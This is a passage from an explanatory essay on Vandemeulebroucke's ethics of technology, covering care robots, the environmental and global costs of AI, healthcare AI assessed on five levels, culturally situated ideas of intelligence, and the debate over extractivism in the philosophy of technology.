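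Social dignity has the advantage of applying to people with dementia even when they can't argue their case in a meeting. But Felber and colleagues recognise that a resident who needs help only with hygiene could lose most human contact if a robot took over. To find out whether that would happen, a home would have to look at its staffing and daily routines, as Vandemeulebroucke recommends. The two proposals work better together, because the discussion can reveal what threatens the dignity a home is trying to protect.

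### What Christian anthropology adds

The 2024 article *Christian anthropology-based contributions to the ethics of socially assistive robots* argues that people's answers to ethical questions about care robots depend on what they think a human being is. Chris Gastmans is the first of its eight authors and Vandemeulebroucke the last. The others are Edoardo Sinibaldi, Richard Lerner, Miguel Yáñez, László Kovács, Laura Palazzani and Renzo Pegoraro.

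Gastmans and colleagues draw seven considerations about human nature from the Bible, Roman Catholic documents and recent research. They claim only that these considerations can inspire people who develop or use care robots, in a dialogue that includes secular views. They think people of both religious and secular worldviews have a responsibility in this debate.

This fits the earlier argument fairly well. If moral judgements grow out of people's histories, a believer in a Flemish nursing home should be able to speak as one, since Catholicism is part of that history in much of Flanders. The considerations fit less well if they are meant to be true of all people at all times, because the 2019 article treats moral views as products of their period and open to revision. Few churches would describe their teaching on human nature that way. The authors offer the considerations as inspiration, which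 lets them avoid choosing between these two views.

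## His arguments about the global costs of AI

Vandemeulebroucke's advice on care robots allows a care home to decide not to use them. At Bonn, he and his colleagues argued that people should also be free not to use AI, and that they need to consider the harm it does to people and places its users never see.

### Carefulness and desirability

Two German organisations, AlgorithmWatch and the Institute for Ecological Economy Research, proposed 13 criteria for judging how sustainable an AI system is. In *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability*, Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe (2022) welcomed the proposal but thought it repeated the mistakes of earlier AI guidelines. Larissa Bolte, also at the Bonn lab, wrote the draft, and the other two revised it and supervised the work. The title's distinction between carefulness and desirability comes from an earlier text,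 which the three credit to Vandemeulebroucke and others.

One mistake was to treat ethics as a checklist. An evaluator with 13 criteria needs to know how to weigh them, whether a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another, and how many a system must meet to count as sustainable. Bolte and her co-authors found no clear answers.

They called the other mistake an "ethics of carefulness". People who take this approach treat AI as a given and try to limit its harm. The German proposal defined sustainable AI as a system that respects planetary boundaries, doesn't worsen economic problems and doesn't endanger social cohesion, so every part of the definition is about avoiding harm. The proposal also has evaluators judge one system at a time. Bolte and colleagues compared AI with farming and making clothes, which cause much more serious problems when done at mass scale.

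Someone who takes an "ethics of desirability" approach first asks whether a system should exist at all, given how much AI there already is. The article illustrates this with an example from Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology whose ideas Vandemeulebroucke had used in his work on robots. An architect who wants to save energy turns a house towards the sun, and that one decision helps to provide warmth and light as well as shelter. An architect who wanted the cheapest house would make other choices. Ethical goals should similarly shape a technology from the start, because adding them later is expensive.

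The example is a little too convenient, because energy efficiency, unlike sustainability, is a single goal that an architect can measure. Bolte and colleagues proposed defining sustainability as the maintenance of a complex system's organisation and structure, whether that system is a forest, an economy or a society. They conceded that this definition is only descriptive, since it gives no basis for deciding which systems deserve to be maintained. They left that question to later research, although an ethics of desirability is of little use without an answer.

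The contrast with carefulness is also less sharp than the article suggests. A careful ethicist who finds that a data centre would empty a town's wells can reject it. Bolte and colleagues can fairly say that people who write about AI and the environment seldom consider doing so. *The ethics in sustainable AI* (Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 publications on AI's environmental impact and found only three that mentioned not developing a system as an option. The 2022 article was one of them, and van Wynsberghe had co-written another. Eighty-two of the publications assumed that following their recommendations could make AI more sustainable or more equitable.

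The reviewers searched a single database in March 2024 and acknowledged that they may have missed work in philosophy, where the question is probably more common. Two of them, Nynke van Uffelen and Lode Lauwaert, have some connection to Vandemeulebroucke, as both were on the programme of the 2025 Leuven workshop with him.

### AI as a world object

In a talk for the Goethe-Institut, Vandemeulebroucke said that his technical knowledge of AI was "quite minimal" and that he approached the subject from a social and political angle. He saw AI mainly as automated statistical analysis, and he was concerned with what people need to make and run it.

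He described AI as a "world object", a technology whose production and use affect the whole world. Van Wynsberghe and colleagues had developed this description from the work of Feenberg and the French philosopher Michel Serres. It involves three connected global networks, and in the talk he gave examples of the damage in each.

| Network | What it covers | Examples from the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-environmental | Raw materials and the labour needed to obtain them | Mines pollute soil and water; informal workers burn electronic waste to recover gold, silver and copper |
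| Socio-material | Chips, cables, data centres and other equipment | The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC used 63 million tonnes of water in 2019 and clashed with local farmers over drought in 2021 |
| Digital | Software, training and use | Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, directly consumed 700,000 litres of water |

Most researchers have looked at a narrower range of AI's global effects. All 92 publications in the review by Kudina and colleagues discussed energy use and emissions, but only 22 dealt with materials such as rare metals or electronic waste, and five mentioned water. Four, including the article by Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe, covered both water and materials.

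The figures in the talk need more caution than the general point. Those on water and energy are for models that developers have long since replaced. Vandemeulebroucke also seems to have made an error when he said that training a language model had emitted about 34,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while an average person emits 11,000 kilograms a year. The world average is closer to 5,000 kilograms, so the 11,000 looks like a figure in pounds. The correct figure would make the difference larger.

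His numbers for electronic waste are out of date too. His 2024 article on AI in healthcare gives 53.6 million tonnes for 2019, of which 17.4% was formally managed, and a forecast of 74.7 million tonnes for 2030. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor 2024* counted 62 million tonnes for 2022, of which 22.3% was documented as properly collected and recycled, and forecast 82 million tonnes for 2030. Both counts include everything from refrigerators to phones, so they show how badly the world handles discarded electronics, but not AI's share of the waste.

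Vandemeulebroucke and his colleagues also held that using AI to protect the environment is acceptable only if the AI itself doesn't harm the environment. Hardly any physical technology could meet that condition. If a system that predicts forest fires saves far more forest than its hardware destroys, it is hard to see why anyone should refuse to use it. He was more persuasive when he asked his audience to distinguish what people need AI for from what they merely wish to do with it, though he did not explain who should make that distinction.

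### The case against a local ethics

Medicine is a good test of that distinction because few needs are more serious than health. Vandemeulebroucke (2024) outlined his position in *The Ethical Dimension of AI-Systems in Healthcare*, for a conference in May 2024, and developed it in the longer article of that year. He wrote both alone.

Vandemeulebroucke criticizes what he calls the "local isolationist" view of AI. It is local because people consider the system only from the standpoint of a particular patient, hospital or society. They talk about using AI for "our" health without defining who "we" are. It is isolationist because they picture AI as a digital tool with no connection to mines, factories or power stations.

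He argues that this picture affects which ethical problems people notice, and that principlism, the four-principle approach he had already criticised in his work on robots, fits that picture too closely. Principlism concentrates on the relationship between doctor and patient. The bioethicist Henk ten Have had complained that this makes health look purely individual. Vandemeulebroucke adds that ethicists who apply the principles to AI usually take the system's arrival for granted and turn moral questions into technical ones, such as how to make a program easier to explain.

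The best part of the argument appeals to medicine's own purpose. Mining and the informal processing of electronic waste increase the risk of cancer and lung disease, so a hospital that buys AI to improve health may contribute to illness elsewhere, which it can't easily dismiss as outside its concern. Vandemeulebroucke concluded that AI in healthcare might be a new global health issue. He drew on the biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter, who complained in the 1980s that bioethicists had forgotten the ecological half of their field.

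He proposes instead to examine AI on five levels: individual-relational, organisational, societal, global and historical. He had used versions of the first three in his work on care robots, where he placed environmental impact under the societal level. He now places it under a separate global level and adds a historical level for effects on later generations.

### A hospital imaging system on the five levels

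Suppose a hospital wants to buy a system that marks possible tumours on lung scans. At the individual-relational level, its ethics committee would ask what happens to patients' scans, whether patients and doctors still have a meaningful part in the diagnosis, and whether radiologists feel that the system takes away the work they are expert in. Vandemeulebroucke thinks the usual principles work well at this level.

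At the organisational level, radiologists might accept the system's marks too readily because a machine seems objective, which is called automation bias. They might also ignore good advice because it comes from a machine. Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley also argue that if a worse system harms patients, every hospital has a duty to get the best one. Hospitals could then have to keep replacing their systems as better products appear.

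The societal level includes bias. If the developers trained the system on scans that left out many women, older people, ethnic minorities or rural patients, it may serve those groups less well. The supplier also becomes a new power in healthcare, with influence over the hospital and its patients.

At the global level, which most committees would probably leave out, Vandemeulebroucke would have them consider the metals in the hardware, the water and electricity that chipmakers and data centres use, and what happens to the equipment once it is replaced. Healthcare already causes nearly 5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, while thousands of health centres in poorer countries have no electricity. People who live near the mines and waste dumps are among the least likely to have AI check their scans.

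At the historical level, the committee would ask what kind of healthcare and world it wants to leave to future generations. If radiologists come to depend on the system, a later generation may find it hard to give up, even if the environmental harm turns out to be great. Vandemeulebroucke recommends precaution and wants hospitals to ask this while they can still change their plans. In a footnote, he adds that ethicists should also look at the past.

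The exercise would lead the committee to consider questions it would otherwise miss, but the committee might not be able to answer them. The evidence in the article concerns mining, chipmaking and electronic waste in general, and he gives no estimate for any medical system. A program that sorts scans may need far less computing than a large language model, and the scanner also contains metals and uses electricity. Earlier diagnosis might spare some patients long treatment, which also harms the environment. Without figures from the supplier, the committee can't tell whether the distant harm is serious or trivial.

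### Could the principle of justice do the same work?

A principlist could reply that none of this requires a new approach. Justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, and neither it nor non-maleficence is limited to people in the same hospital or country. If miners fall ill so that patients elsewhere get faster diagnoses, both principles seem to apply.

The bioethicist Cristina Richie, whose work Kudina and colleagues discuss, treats justice as a principle of bioethics and uses it to question whether healthcare AI is worth its carbon emissions. Her publication is the third in the review that considers not developing a system. In its guidance on AI, which Vandemeulebroucke lists among the works influenced by principlism, the World Health Organization also asks designers to minimise their systems' ecological footprint.

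Vandemeulebroucke is right about how people commonly use the principles, but he does not show that the principles themselves are local. In the conference abstract he calls principlism "unsuitable" for dealing with environmental impacts, then says that his approach complements it. The second claim is easier to defend. A committee that has only the word "justice" to work from may never think of mining, and adding a global level to its form would at least require it to write something there.

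The levels are harder to apply when they conflict. Suppose the imaging system would save several lives a year at the hospital, while its production adds slightly to pollution in a mining region. The individual level would favour buying it and the global level would count against it, and Vandemeulebroucke gives no rule for weighing the two. Bolte and colleagues had criticised checklists for the same omission two years earlier. Vandemeulebroucke could reasonably answer that the levels are meant to help people analyse a problem, not score it, but the committee would still have to decide whether to buy the system.

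Like him, Fiske, Radhuber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Climate change and health* that AI ethicists treat environmental harm as secondary, and that global health and bioethics have largely neglected its effects on health. They examine how environmental impact changes the commitments already in AI ethics frameworks, rather than adding levels. They also propose practical measures, including better reporting and auditing, as part of a culture of "intentional AI".

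Their proposals would give the hospital some of the figures it lacks, but reporting can't replace the decision. Kudina and colleagues noticed that many authors treat AI's environmental impact as a transparency problem, as if measuring the damage would fix it. A hospital could receive an excellent report on an imaging system and buy the system without asking whether it needs one.

### Whose idea of intelligence?

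The people harmed by AI also have little say in what counts as intelligence. "Mind who's testing", a 2025 article that Vandemeulebroucke co-wrote (listed on PhilPeople), argues that the dominant ideas of intelligence in AI come from the Global North, roughly the world's richer and more powerful countries. It warns that developers who apply these ideas everywhere risk seriously harming vulnerable people.

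They start by observing that calling someone intelligent both describes and praises them, and that different cultures praise different abilities. IQ tests common in North America reward speed, while people in Uganda may regard taking time to think as a sign of intelligence. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed their early test to find French schoolchildren who needed special education. In the United States, Lewis Terman later used such tests to rank people and to defend the position of educated white men as the social elite.

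The authors see a similar risk in the Turing test, in which a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. They want researchers to keep the idea of intelligence but use several conceptions of it, choosing among them according to where people will use the system.

Language models can now pass the version in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, judges took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for a human 23% of the time, about as often as the much more capable GPT-4o when it wasn't told to adopt a persona. Some chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be AI. This supports the view that the test partly measures what judges expect of machines and people, although it doesn't show that those expectations come from the Global North.

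The argument also has less force for many practical systems. It rests on the belief that AI always depends on some conception of intelligence, but a hospital can judge a tumour detector by how many tumours it finds and misses, without deciding whether it is intelligent. Whether the training scans resemble those of the hospital's patients is a more pressing question.

### The extractivist blindspot

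In 2025 Vandemeulebroucke extended his criticism from medical ethics to the philosophy of technology. He, Pelger and Bolte argued in "Being Blinded by the Concrete" that the field overlooks extractivism, an economic and political order built on taking raw materials from places that bear most of the damage.

Vandemeulebroucke and his co-authors criticize the "empirical turn", the move by philosophers from grand theories of technology to the study of particular devices. A philosopher who studies a smartphone in this way might ask how it changes its owner's attention or friendships, but because the study starts with a finished phone, the philosopher overlooks the mines and factories that produced it. They think the approach also encourages ethicists to look for technical solutions instead of questioning the economic order.

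As an alternative, they turned to Māori philosophy, in which relations that belong to a particular place and time are more basic than separate things. Two of its concepts are *whakapapa*, a genealogy that connects people with the rest of nature, and *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. On such a view, a computer chip has something like a family history, which includes the ore, the river beside the mine and the people who worked there. They chose an indigenous tradition because it is far from the ways of thinking that accompanied extraction in the Global North.

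In *Vertical Technologies and Relational Values* (2025), Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher at Utrecht University, accepts most of the diagnosis. He points out that a major handbook on the empirical turn hardly mentions the environment, and that there is almost no ethics of mining, although people have mined for tens of thousands of years. But he objects that the empirical turn is no longer the whole field. One of his examples of more recent, environmentally aware work is by van Wynsberghe, who heads Vandemeulebroucke's lab.

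Hopster also includes Feenberg among the philosophers of the empirical turn. This is awkward for Vandemeulebroucke, who had used Feenberg's ideas to argue that care robots are never neutral and that societies can choose between technological paths. It doesn't make those arguments wrong, since Feenberg could be right about how societies shape machines and still say too little about where the metal in them comes from.

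Hopster's main objection is that the 2025 article still starts from objects, even if it adds their history. He would start from socio-technical systems, which include institutions and supply chains as well as devices. He borrows a model of digital technology with seven layers: resources, chips, networks, the cloud, intelligence, applications and connected devices. Including raw materials as a layer of the system would make them harder for philosophers to forget.

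In practice the two positions are close. A world object with three global networks already looks much like a layered system, and Bolte and colleagues had asked in 2022 for an analysis of whole systems. But the word "object" tends to make people think of a thing, and the layers would help our hospital see what to ask each supplier.

The disagreement about Māori philosophy is more substantial. Hopster says he has a hunch that philosophers of technology won't adopt such unfamiliar terms. He suggests "relational values", a concept from the United Nations-backed scientific panel on biodiversity, which drew on indigenous thought. A landscape has relational value if it is part of a community's identity, so that no other landscape could replace it. He also recommends work on environmental justice and climate reparations.

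He may be right that his colleagues will accept "relational value" more easily than "guardianship", but the change could lose the idea that people have duties towards a place. "Relational value" describes only why the place matters to them, so a mining company could acknowledge that value, pay compensation and continue mining.

"Non-extractivist Technology and Non-Extractivist Thought", the 2026 reply to Hopster, begins by noting that he agrees about the blindspot but wants a different solution. The title suggests that the dispute over concepts still matters to Vandemeulebroucke's side. If extractivism has influenced how philosophers think as well as what companies mine, a concept's familiarity is a poor reason to choose it. Hopster could still answer that a better concept won't change much if hardly anyone uses it.
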